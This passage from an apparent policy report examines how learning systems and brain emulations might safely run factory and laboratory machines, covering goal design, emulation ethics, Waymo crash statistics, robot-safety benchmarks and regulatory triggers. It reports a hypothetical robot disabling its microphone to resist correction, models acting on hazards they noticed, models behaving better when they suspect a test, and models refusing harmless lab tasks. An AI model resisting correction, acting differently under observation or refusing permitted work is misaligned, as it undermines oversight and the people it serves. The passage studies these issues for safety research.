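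This can go wrong in two ways. The original score may be a poor version of what people want, as when a company tells its AI manager to raise the share price and nothing else. Or the stored scores may drift from the original one, so the machine ends up valuing something its designers never intended. Byrnes cites Hawkins as an example of the second problem, because Hawkins hopes people will use the neocortex to overrule the drives of their older brain regions.

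Byrnes also explains how a machine could resist correction without anybody programming it to. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee sees its owner coming to ask for tea instead. It predicts that if it hears the order, it will never fetch the coffee. Its Judge still scores plans by whether the coffee gets fetched, so switching off the microphone scores higher than listening. A better goal would include obeying new orders, but Byrnes does not think anyone knows how to install one precisely.

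Byrnes's weakest assumption is that the Judge must be simple. A developer could train a neural network to do the judging, as Byrnes accepts, but would still need training examples that distinguish real obedience from behaviour that only looks obedient. Byrnes seems to be right on the main point. Language models have developed much as he describes, with companies first training a model to predict text and then using rewards to make it carry out tasks.

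In a factory, the two positions lead to different machines. Suppose a brain-like system learns how a bottling plant works. If it only answers questions, such as how a 5% faster conveyor would affect the filling line, it is close to Hawkins's map, and a person or a conventional controller decides what to do. The main danger is a wrong answer, and staff can check answers against the plant's records.

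Even this system can act if its output is connected to equipment, as with the rainfall forecast that opens a dam. Byrnes notes that the prediction "I will move my arm" makes itself true if it is sent to the arm's muscles. Hawkins's argument is therefore a reason to keep the system's output away from actuators, but it is little reassurance about a system that already controls them.

If the owner wants the system to run the plant unaided, the system needs a Judge to score its work. A score of one point per bottle leaves out broken glass and tired staff, and the system may earn more points by ignoring an order to change products halfway through a shift. The owner can deduct points for such problems, but only for those somebody has thought of. Byrnes also recommends fixed safeguards, especially while a system is new and inexperienced, but neither he nor Bostrom expects them to contain a highly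 intelligent machine.

Hawkins also argues that a machine with a bad goal would be a threat only if it could stop people from interfering, which would require control of most of the world's communications, production and transport. He adds that people do not let one person launch a nuclear missile or control the whole internet. This reassurance supports a restriction, perhaps more than he intended, because it depends on somebody limiting the machine's reach. His threshold for a threat is also very high, since control of a single chlorine plant would be enough to kill many people nearby.

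### An emulated person as an operator

A faithful emulation of a person would not need a Judge, because it would already have human motives. It might dislike the thought of hurting anyone and understand an instruction as it was meant. But human motives include boredom and resentment, and human employees sometimes sabotage equipment. Motives also depend on neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole groups of neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models still omit it. If an emulation copied an operator's wiring accurately but their brain chemistry poorly, it might have the operator's knowledge but lack their caution.

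The ability to copy an emulation would change the safety case most. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, tests and edits her for years, then sells copies around the world. An owner could examine one copy thoroughly and learn something about all of them. But the copies would also share weaknesses, which is the class break that Schneier described in electronic locks.

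Copies would also weaken rules that require two people to approve a dangerous action. If two human operators each miss one bad order in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. Two identical copies that see the same screen may make the same mistake, and then the second approval adds no protection. If one copy wanted to cause harm, the other might agree. The second approval should come from a different person or from a conventional device.

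Hardware limits how fast an emulation could run, so speed is a smaller problem than it may seem. According to a rough estimate from 2026, one emulation at human speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Its maximum would be about five times human speed, because the chips have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, which at that speed leaves only 20 millionths of a second per step. Better hardware could raise this limit. Emma, whose story is set in the 2080s, experiences ten million years in under two calendar years, which would take a million copies at five times human speed.

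An emulation that thinks five times faster than its human supervisor has more time to plan between movements, although valves close no sooner. The supervisor also has less time to respond. If the supervisor takes 20 seconds to consider a request, the emulation has 100 seconds of experience in which to prepare the next one. Speed and force limits in the controller are unaffected, but human approval becomes harder to rely on.

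Editing an emulation complicates certification, because the owner would need to repeat the safety tests after each edit. A small change to a person's brain chemistry, such as a drug, can alter mood and judgment, and an editor who changes an emulation's memory for valve numbers might accidentally make her more reckless. The owner could also freeze the emulation after testing, as a permit might require for a trained controller. Freezing has little downside for a valve controller, but a frozen emulation could not form lasting memories, so she would forget last week's near miss. This would make her worse at her job and probably wrong her as well.

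These uncertainties support a broader argument from 2026 that emulations are not clearly more trustworthy than other AI. Researchers can already inspect and test language models in great detail, and they will probably have put far more work into making them safe by the time an emulation exists. Ordinary people are not always trustworthy, and nobody knows how a person would behave after waking up as software. Errors in the brain model could leave the emulation in a state like drunkenness or psychosis. Schons first studied brain emulation mainly as a way to make AI safer, but is now less certain that it would help.

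The argument is persuasive about the first emulations, which would be new and hard to check. It is less convincing about a mature emulation with a long record, which might understand a vague safety instruction better than an unfamiliar AI system would. For now, emulations are too expensive for factories. Running one would cost $20,000 an hour or more, and an owner could hire a whole shift of human operators for far less.

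### Which research should come first

The order of discoveries may affect the danger as much as the design of any one machine. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that earlier emulation would probably be safer because computers would be slower, so emulations would change the world more gradually and people would have longer to adapt. They also think scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer because the first population of emulations would be larger. They consider this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

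Research has not followed the first of these orders. The Shenzhen machine can already run a network the size of a human brain, but the best brain map so far is of a fly. If a good map of a human brain became available tomorrow, much of the hardware needed to run it would already exist. The high running cost would still limit the number of emulations at first, which gives some protection against the sudden change that Eckersley and Sandberg worry about.

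Critics of emulation research warn that it could become dangerous before anyone finishes emulating a person. A project must first build partial copies, such as an artificial mouse cortex that learns well. Another group could enlarge that cortex and train it with ordinary AI methods, producing a powerful learning system with none of the human motives that were supposed to make emulation safe. Supporters reply that a realistic project would begin with flies and mice, whose emulations are easy to compare with the animals and unlikely to become dangerous. This does not fully answer the critics, who worry about what another group would do with the mouse emulation. Byrnes favours mapping the brain regions that produce social instincts such as compassion, because this could help people design good motives without adding much to a machine's abilities.

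Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power from theft, and destabilising if they cannot. Publishing the software also seems safer to them if the computers that run emulations are secure, but may be more dangerous if they are not. They lean towards open research. Somebody who steals an emulated factory operator gets a skilled worker who knows the plant and may remember passwords. The factory owner can reduce the loss by storing passwords outside the emulation and cancelling them after a theft.

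### Licensing an operator and confining a person

Bradley and Saad use Emma's story to describe ten wrongs that a company could commit while making an emulation safe. The company creates her for its own purposes and destroys many of her copies. It makes her suffer, deceives her about whether she is in a test, rewrites her beliefs and watches her thoughts. It exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. A company would have to avoid or justify all ten, and Bradley and Saad suspect there are others no one has thought of.

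Their argument allows for doubt about whether Emma is conscious. They think it reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that she is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1%. At a 1% chance, if the company mistreats her for ten million years of experience, the expected harm equals that of mistreating a person for 100,000 years. People do not accept a risk anywhere near 1% from airlines or drinks companies.

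Bradley and Saad direct the argument at alignment, the attempt to give AI goals that fit human values. They leave capability limits aside, though they say these could also lead to mistreatment. Limits on reach might avoid some of the ten wrongs. A company that relies on Emma's goodwill has a reason to deceive her in tests and edit her beliefs until she passes. If a separate pressure switch protects the plant whatever she wants, the company has less reason to do either. But a limit makes confinement and stunting more likely.

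Whether a limit confines Emma depends on how much it takes away. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator needs a licence for a particular plant. Someone who fails the exam can't operate that plant's controls, but can still go home, talk to friends and find other work. Hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the applicant. The same rule would presumably not wrong Emma either, if she could take a fair test and challenge the result. Because of her particular risks, she might need a stricter licence than a human, such as one that lapses whenever she is edited and covers a fixed number of copies.

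An emulation is unusually easy to imprison because she depends on computer connections for everything she sees, says or does, and confinement can take away almost all of this at once. Bradley and Saad argue that imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however much freedom the prison allows inside, so a pleasant virtual world would not excuse the company. Denying connections by default is sensible for a valve controller, but an owner who did this with every one of Emma's connections would be putting her in solitary confinement. Under a rule that respected her interests, the owner would deny her access to dangerous equipment by default but leave her free to talk, read and contact people outside the company. That contact would also let her arrange physical action through others, so allowing it would reduce safety.

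The licence comparison has a weakness, because a human applicant has legal rights, pay and the freedom to refuse the job. Emma has none of these in the story, and a fair exam would not make up for that. The company could design her to enjoy her work and accept its limits, but Bradley and Saad doubt that this would count as consent. The company would have shaped her wishes before she could agree to the process, and would probably have deceived her too. If it appealed to the greater good, one could object that it created the danger by building her.

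They conclude that companies should delay making such beings until they can treat them properly. For factories, this favours a rule that applies before the emulation exists. A government could then forbid plant owners to commission an emulated person for hazardous work without taking away any freedom that people already had. A later ban would restrict emulated people whose only work, and perhaps only reason for existing, was to run the plant.

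The 1% argument does not show that an emulation should have access to dangerous machines. Refusing her the controls of a chlorine tank probably does her little harm, while a leak could kill people whose moral status is not in doubt. The argument is a stronger reason to avoid total isolation, deletion and forced editing. It also affects the design of an emergency stop. If an emulated operator is moving a crane towards a worker, the stop button should cut power to the crane's motors. Cutting power to the computer that runs her might destroy her memories or end her life, and the crane might keep moving on its last command.

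## How safely learning systems run machines: records and tests

No emulated person has run a machine, so the evidence on safety comes from ordinary learning systems, and its quality varies widely. Driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles, and their record can be compared with that of human drivers. For language models that command robots, nearly all the evidence comes from tests.

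### Data centres and fusion

Google's AI company DeepMind was early in giving a learning system control of heavy equipment. In 2016 it trained neural networks on sensor data to recommend cooling settings for a data centre, and reported cutting cooling energy by up to 40%. Staff decided whether to apply the recommendations. Two years later DeepMind let the system act directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of possible settings, discarded any that broke the operators' safety limits and sent its choice to the data centre, where the local controls checked it again. Operators could take over at any time. The savings averaged about 30%. ENEOS later made the same move from recommendations to direct control at Yokkaichi.

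Fusion control was harder because no person could review each command. A tokamak, a common type of experimental fusion reactor, uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas away from its walls. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne described a controller that learned in a simulator and then worked on a real tokamak without further training. It set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

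Both projects showed that a learned controller can do useful work on real equipment, but neither provides much evidence about rare failures. A run on the Lausanne machine lasts about two seconds, so even a thousand perfect runs would add up to little more than half an hour of operation.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has a far longer record. Its cars do all the driving within set areas and conditions, although the software can request information from a remote worker in unusual situations. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

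To get these figures, Waymo starts with the crash reports it must file with the federal government. It counts any crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It then raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

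The last step is the easiest to dispute, since the 32% is a national estimate and the true share may differ from city to city. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, but Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents in which the automation was off, then kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo had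 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure. The institute still relied on Waymo for the crash reports and mileage.

Some critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their view that the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the gap. The study does not separate out drunk or tired drivers, so it cannot show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive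 driver. Waymo says that the mileage of such drivers is unknown, so their crash rate cannot be calculated.

The improvement also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear collisions, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169. Other drivers probably caused many of those 88. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal reports from all companies and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as the reverse. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could contribute, though Jang found no sign of it in the data.

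### What the crash figures leave out

About half of driverless crashes involve an empty car, which has no passengers to injure. Jang calculated that people were hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Empty cars affect how often a crash injures somebody, but this calculation doesn't measure how often cars crash. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82% fewer, which is good evidence against the idea that empty seats explain the whole result.

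Waymo says deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison. A raw count of deaths also shows little about their causes. For example, *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a motorcyclist who hit the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after a passing car struck him. The death counts as one involving a Waymo, which is reasonable in a comparison that leaves out fault for everybody.

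Crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites, although federal data showed no such crash in Phoenix. California barred the cars from its freeways that November. The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so regulators could not have learned of either problem from it. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told reporters that dashboards of overall results can serve as publicity and make such unusual cases seem less important.

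The biggest gap in the evidence is that Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, as Waymo does voluntarily. IIHS found 50 crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars that people would probably have reported to the police, but without mileage it could not calculate a crash rate for either company. The evidence therefore supports conclusions only about Waymo's cars on particular streets. Before relying on it for driverless cars in general, a regulator would have to make every company report its miles.

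### Humanoids and automated laboratories

Humanoid robots have a much shorter record in factories. Figure, a Californian robot company, reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading over 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. The job was repetitive and the parts were always the same, so success there is weak evidence about how a robot would perform if it moved between workstations.

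Factory injuries are harder to interpret. *Embodied AI* cites several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies brought in AI-controlled robots. Some of the increase could come from robots hitting people, and some from workers having to keep up with a faster line. These problems need different remedies, so a plant owner would need to record the cause of each injury and the hours worked beside the robots.

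Automated laboratories tend to publish what they made. The A-Lab at Berkeley, for example, ran for 17 days in 2023 and attempted nearly 60 new inorganic compounds. Its published results include the number of successful attempts but do not measure the risk of a spill or a toxic release. The best recent evidence on laboratory safety comes from simulated tests of the language models that might run the equipment.

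### Language models at the controls

Until recently, a language model usually planned a robot's work and left the movements to a specialised program. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let general models choose the movements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5% of 2,100 simulated attempts across 42 tasks, while the best of 40 specialised robot models completed 19.3%. GPT-6 Astra did well on tasks that depended on understanding an instruction and badly on those that needed precision or quick reactions. On real robot arms, it gave unsafe commands that damaged the equipment.

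Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, report that Zhang's team stopped those hardware tests after 33 recorded trials. In its own experiments, Leet's team put ordinary software between the model and the arms to keep commands within the arms' operating limits and cap how far an arm could travel in one action. They tested nine models on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. The best models scored 45% to 48%, with credit for partly finished work. In one common failure, the robot knocked an object off the table and could not recover it.

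These robots are still clumsy, but they are improving so quickly that a lasting rule should not depend on it. The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The doubling must stop soon because a score cannot exceed 100%, but a test from the summer is already a poor guide to a model that someone might install in the winter.

A more skilful robot can also carry out a dangerous instruction more reliably, so several groups have tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in conversation still refuse them when they control a robot. Lindahl (2025) describes an early study from King's College London, the University of Birmingham and Carnegie Mellon in which popular models failed several tests of safety and discrimination. The researchers wanted regular risk assessments before such models control robots.

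Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models five dangerous jobs, such as placing a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 19% when they moved a simulated robot by choosing positions for its grippers. In 612 trials of the same kind on a real robot, they refused 18%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

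Models often failed to recognise an object, which explains some of this, but telling them what was on the table did not raise the refusal rate in simulation. In the 174 runs where a model went along with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cited these dangers in text. Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came after it had started moving. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for six models on four of the jobs. Most of the models usually refused to stab a doll, but none refused any of the other three jobs more than 5% of the time.

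### Ordinary requests with hidden hazards

When a factory or laboratory worker asks a robot to do something dangerous, the request is usually routine and the danger lies in the surroundings. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested models on such requests with six laboratory and five household tasks. In one, the model is told to put everything that needs cooling into a fridge, but the fridge is for reagents and one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture. Each model got the same information in six settings, from a plain question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm.

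The 11,480 episodes included harmless versions of each task. On the hazardous tasks, the average rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm, and on the laboratory tasks alone it rose from 14% to 42%. The increase came almost entirely from three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate rose from 2% to 80%. The two OpenAI models stayed at or below 10% throughout, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31%.

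In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model flagged the hazard before acting. DeepSeek's model reasoned that mixing two chemicals would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour first and mention the gas in its report. Models that refused at first sometimes gave way when the operator insisted without offering new facts about the hazard, and they did so about twice as often with the robot as in chat.

Refusing also has a drawback. The OpenAI models never gave in when an operator insisted, but they left about a fifth to a quarter of the harmless tasks unfinished, mostly in the laboratory. With the arm, they declined hazardous jobs 84% of the time even when there was a safe way to do them. Staff who keep getting refusals over harmless liquids may well look for a model that refuses less often.

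Alt's results for OpenAI's models look much better than those of Sun and colleagues, who found that every model they tested refused less once it controlled a robot. The two studies used different tasks and controls. Alt's robot had ready-made actions such as "pick" and "pour" and could look up what a bottle contained, while most of Sun's robot tests required the model to work out each movement from camera images. Whatever the cause, a buyer should not assume that a model's score with one set of controls will hold with another.

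Both benchmarks are small. Alt used eleven simulated tasks, and Sun and colleagues used five tasks with one wording each. The models may also behave better when they detect signs of a test. In Alt's data, DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning raised the possibility of a test and in 39% of the others.

Extra training can reduce how often a robot completes hazardous tasks. *HazardArena* (2026) describes tests of π0, a specialised robot model, on a real arm. After training on safe tasks only, it completed 39.6% of matched hazardous ones. When the researchers added examples of refusal, that fell to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed at about 47%. Since the robot failed at more than half of the safe tasks, it may have failed at some hazardous ones because it lacked the skill to complete them. The researchers warn that a low rate of completed harm does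 not prove that the robot understood the danger.

*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Science Robotics*, concludes that robots need several layers of safeguards that take account of the situation, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. The benchmark results also support this conclusion, since models often notice a hazard and act anyway, even when nobody tricks them. A separate program that checks each "pour" against the chemical records could stop some of the resulting accidents.

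The testers put a hazard into every hazardous task, so these percentages measure how often a model acts unsafely when it meets a hazard, not how often accidents would happen. If a laboratory robot carries out 20 instructions an hour and one instruction in 10,000 hides a serious hazard, the robot meets one about every 500 hours. A model that acts unsafely 47% of the time would then cause an incident roughly every 1,100 hours, and one that does so 10% of the time would cause one every 5,000 hours. The hazard frequency is a guess, and a real laboratory would have to measure it.

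### How many hours without a failure

Safety engineers often want serious failures to be much rarer than that. A common target is fewer than one in 10 million hours, the minimum IEC 61508 sets for a SIL 3 safety function in continuous use. Testing alone can support such a claim only if it runs for an enormous number of hours.

If a machine fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%. At that rate, λn is about 3, so the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour.

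Showing that a system has fewer than one serious failure in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours of operation with no serious failures. A machine that never stops runs for 8,760 hours a year, so this would take about 3,400 machine-years, or almost three and a half years for a thousand robots working day and night. If one serious failure happened along the way, the total would rise to about 47 million hours.

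Existing industrial records are far too short to establish very low failure rates. If the Yokkaichi controller has had no serious failure in four years, or about 35,000 hours, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in about 12,000 hours, or one every 16 months. If the 1,250 hours at BMW were also free of serious failures, the limit there would be one in about 420 hours. The true rates may be far lower.

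The same rule helps in reading Waymo's figures. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for three cities, because its cars had none there. The evidence behind the three results is very different:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human serious-injury crashes per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
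| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The upper limit is well below the human rate in Los Angeles, so the cars' crash rate there is almost certainly lower than that of human drivers, but in Atlanta the limit is above the human rate. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the distance the cars drove in Atlanta, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

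Repeating a test does not always add evidence. The two OpenAI models Alt tested never gave way in the 1,131 episodes in which the operator insisted, which by the 3/n rule would put the chance of giving way below 0.3%. But those episodes repeat the same eleven tasks with the objects in the same places. If only the tasks count as independent, the upper limit is about 24%.

Ordinary accident statistics also provide very little evidence about faults shared by a whole fleet, the class breaks that worry Schneier. A thousand robots running for a year provide a thousand machine-years of evidence about worn gears, but only one fleet-year of evidence about a bad update or a stolen password that could affect all of them on the same day.

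Simulation can add test hours cheaply and is good at exposing a poor system. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated runs of the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The simulated vehicle crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the software perfect information about nearby objects, so the test did not cover errors in detecting them. A good result in simulation would still need evidence from real roads, because the designers may not have thought to simulate the rare events that matter most.

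### Software updates and new sites

The 3/n rule assumes that the machine will stay the same as the one in the record, and an update breaks that assumption. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots around the clock and changes their model every month. Each version collects about 730,000 hours, which is enough to show fewer than one failure in about 240,000 hours. The 10-million-hour target would require about 40 times as many hours. Combining the hours from all versions gives a larger total, but one new version could be much worse than the rest and still hardly change the average.

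Waymo pools the miles driven by its software releases, since splitting them would leave too few for each. This is reasonable for judging the fleet's past effect on road safety. For a new release, the company relies on separate tests before the software reaches the road. A factory owner could do something similar by replaying recorded near misses, trying the new version on a few machines first, and keeping the old one ready. The old version's operating hours still provide some evidence about the new one if the change is small, but engineers need a reason to believe it is small, because retraining a neural network to fix one fault may alter its behaviour elsewhere.

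Moving to a new site changes the hazards even if the software stays the same. On the streets Waymo uses, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow, so its results are weak evidence about how it would perform in a Minneapolis winter. In a factory, a shinier floor could interfere with a camera, or night-shift workers could take a short cut through the robot's area. *Embodied AI* describes a related problem, the "reality gap", in which models trained in simulation fail to behave as intended in the physical world.

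A separate safety device can keep more of its record. If a pressure switch has worked for ten years and the owner replaces only the learned controller, those years still count as evidence about the switch. They count for less if the new controller triggers the switch every day instead of once a year, because it then has more chances to fail.

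## Deciding which systems and which machines a rule covers

A safety record applies to one version of a system, on one machine, at one site, and a restriction has to specify what it covers just as precisely. Drafters can base a rule on how the system is built, how capable it is, how dangerous the machine is, or where the machine works. Each criterion covers a different set of machines and gives firms a different way to follow the rule's wording while defeating its purpose.

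### How the system is built

The simplest rule covers any system that learns or emulates a brain, whatever its job. An inspector can usually tell whether a system is covered from its development records, because training leaves behind data, logs and computing bills.

This trigger doesn't depend on what the system controls. It would cover the neural network that helps a robot vacuum recognise a sock, but not a hand-written program that opens a chlorine valve at the wrong moment. A rule limited to brain emulation would be even odder, because it would cover a toy robot that runs on a model of a roundworm's nervous system but not a language model directing fifty forklifts.

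European law uses this trigger in part. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), lists six categories of product for its strictest checks. An outside body has to assess products in all six, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of the categories cover safety components and embedded safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

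The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so a firm could train a network, freeze it before sale and argue that it no longer evolves. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, rejects that argument because the unpredictability comes from training and remains after the learning stops. On its reading, most machine-learning components with a safety function would need the stricter checks. But the Regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour over a machine's life, which fits better with systems that keep changing after sale. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on either reading until the Commission or a court settles the point.

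Under the narrow reading, a firm that froze its model after testing, as a permit might require, would escape outside assessment. A drafter who wants to include frozen models should write "trained" instead of "self-evolving".

Firms could also convert a learned system into something that looks hand-written. Suppose engineers train a network to set a valve, record its outputs for 100 temperatures at each of 100 pressures, and install the resulting table of 10,000 settings. The controller contains no network but behaves almost exactly as the network did. A search for neural networks in the installed software would miss it, but a definition based on where the behaviour came from would still cover it.

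### How capable it is

A capability trigger addresses the fear of superintelligence most directly, since it exempts simple controllers and applies only above some level of ability. Regulators can estimate ability from the computing used in training or from test results. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

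The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Better training methods produce the same ability with less computing, and a small model can learn from a large one's answers. A firm could also train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under a threshold of 10^25, and then improve its performance by letting it reason for longer before each action.

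Tests measure skill more directly, but the results may depend on the robot's controls, so a firm that wanted a low score could choose controls that reduce it. Thresholds also become outdated quickly. If completion rates keep doubling every 54 days, as they have recently, a robot model that completes 12% of a set of tasks will be followed within four months by one that completes 48%.

"AGI" is a particularly weak threshold, because a vendor could point to one intellectual task its model fails and claim the rule doesn't apply. A better rule would name the tests and let a regulator update them. Even a good capability threshold would not cover a controller with narrow abilities that can burst a reactor.

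### How dangerous the machine is

Safety law has long sorted machines by danger, using quantities such as speed, height, pressure and the amount of toxic material. When the European Commission decides whether a type of machine belongs on the EU's list for special checks, it must consider how severe and reversible an injury would be, how many people it could affect, how often they are exposed and whether they could avoid it. The list includes hand-loaded presses for cold metal whose moving parts can travel more than 6 mm at more than 30 mm a second. In the United States, the federal risk management programme covers a process that holds 2,500 pounds of chlorine.

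Firms do less harm by gaming these thresholds than by gaming most others. A manufacturer that slows its press to 29 mm a second makes it slightly safer. A plant that cuts its chlorine to 2,400 pounds has less to leak, although more frequent deliveries would add risk.

The main gap is weak machines that handle dangerous things. The simulated arm in Alt's tests needed hardly any force to put a *Salmonella* culture in the wrong fridge. A factory scheduler has no motor, but it may control when a 200-tonne press runs. The trigger therefore has to account for everything a system can affect, including through the machines it commands.

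A firm could try to avoid such a rule by calling the scheduler's outputs recommendations and programming the press to accept them all. To prevent this, the rule could treat a system as controlling a machine whenever its output changes what the machine does without a separate human decision. The Machinery Regulation already closes a similar gap by counting a robot as machinery even if it lacks only the software for its intended application, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the law by selling that software later.

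### Where the machine works

Location is the easiest trigger to check, because an inspector needs only a map or a list of sites. It also lets regulators set different rules for the same machine in different places. When California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, for instance, they could still drive on city streets.

A rule based on location works less well for machines that move or act at a distance. A drone can take off outside a protected area and fly in. A rule that keeps learning systems out of a refinery might still let a model in another state control its pumps, so the wording should refer to where the equipment operates rather than where the computer is.

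Exemptions for particular settings are another weak point. The European Union's machinery rules exclude machinery designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, as well as many household appliances. The operator of a permanent robot laboratory might describe its work as a series of temporary experiments. A manufacturer that sells a humanoid for housework might call it a household appliance. Other product laws would still apply to the humanoid, since the exemption covers only appliances that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment.

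### RAND's proposals for robots

Vermeer and colleagues combine capability with location. They picture risk management as a pyramid with safe design at the base. Software should fail gradually, and a faulty robot should move to a corner, roadside or landing area and wait there. People should also monitor crucial points in hazardous work. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, including liability, compulsory standards and bans on the riskiest features. The upper layers depend on the lower ones, since a legal ban on certain software does little if a stranger can install it.

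The proposed restrictions tighten as the robot becomes more capable or the setting more sensitive. A robot vacuum would usually be free to work in homes and offices, but it might need extra rules near vulnerable people or on a military base. The proposal would ban it from the Oval Office, where the risk of spying outweighs the saving in labour, and would ban armed robots with AGI from every civilian setting. The greatest concern behind the proposal is robots with legs or wheels, skilful hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model, because one update or hack could turn millions of them against people.

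A firm could obey the proposed ban on AGI in robot controllers by running the general model on a server and sending the robot one small instruction at a time. A second proposal would close much of this gap by letting robots receive wireless signals only from authorised control sources. But the robot would still have an encrypted link to a human controller, who could pass on instructions from the server.

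The proposal to make a person authorise any controller an AGI builds or downloads is easier to apply, because every installation can be recorded with a name and a date. It is harder to guarantee that the person checks each controller carefully. An engineer who approves 300 controllers in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each one. An engineer might also ask a general model for the code, copy it by hand and claim to have written it. A stronger rule would require the signer to have tested that version on the machine, whoever wrote it.

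Keep-out zones would protect vulnerable sites and crowds. Radio emitters at an oil refinery, for example, could signal drones to stay away, and the law would require drones to carry receivers. This should prevent accidents by lawful operators, but a hijacked drone might not respond to the signal, and hijacking is the danger that worries RAND most.

The most practical proposal is probably to allow only the functions a task needs, a principle borrowed from cybersecurity. A designer would start with the minimum and justify every extra sensor, joint, hand or processor, and any increase in speed or turning force. Nobody has to define AGI, and an inspector can compare the robot with its parts list. The proposal's weakness is that it depends on how narrowly the task is described. "General household help" justifies almost any feature, whereas "carry closed boxes of up to 15 kg between two conveyors"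 does not justify fingers or a microphone. But a narrow description limits what a humanoid can do, and much of its commercial appeal is that one design can do many jobs.

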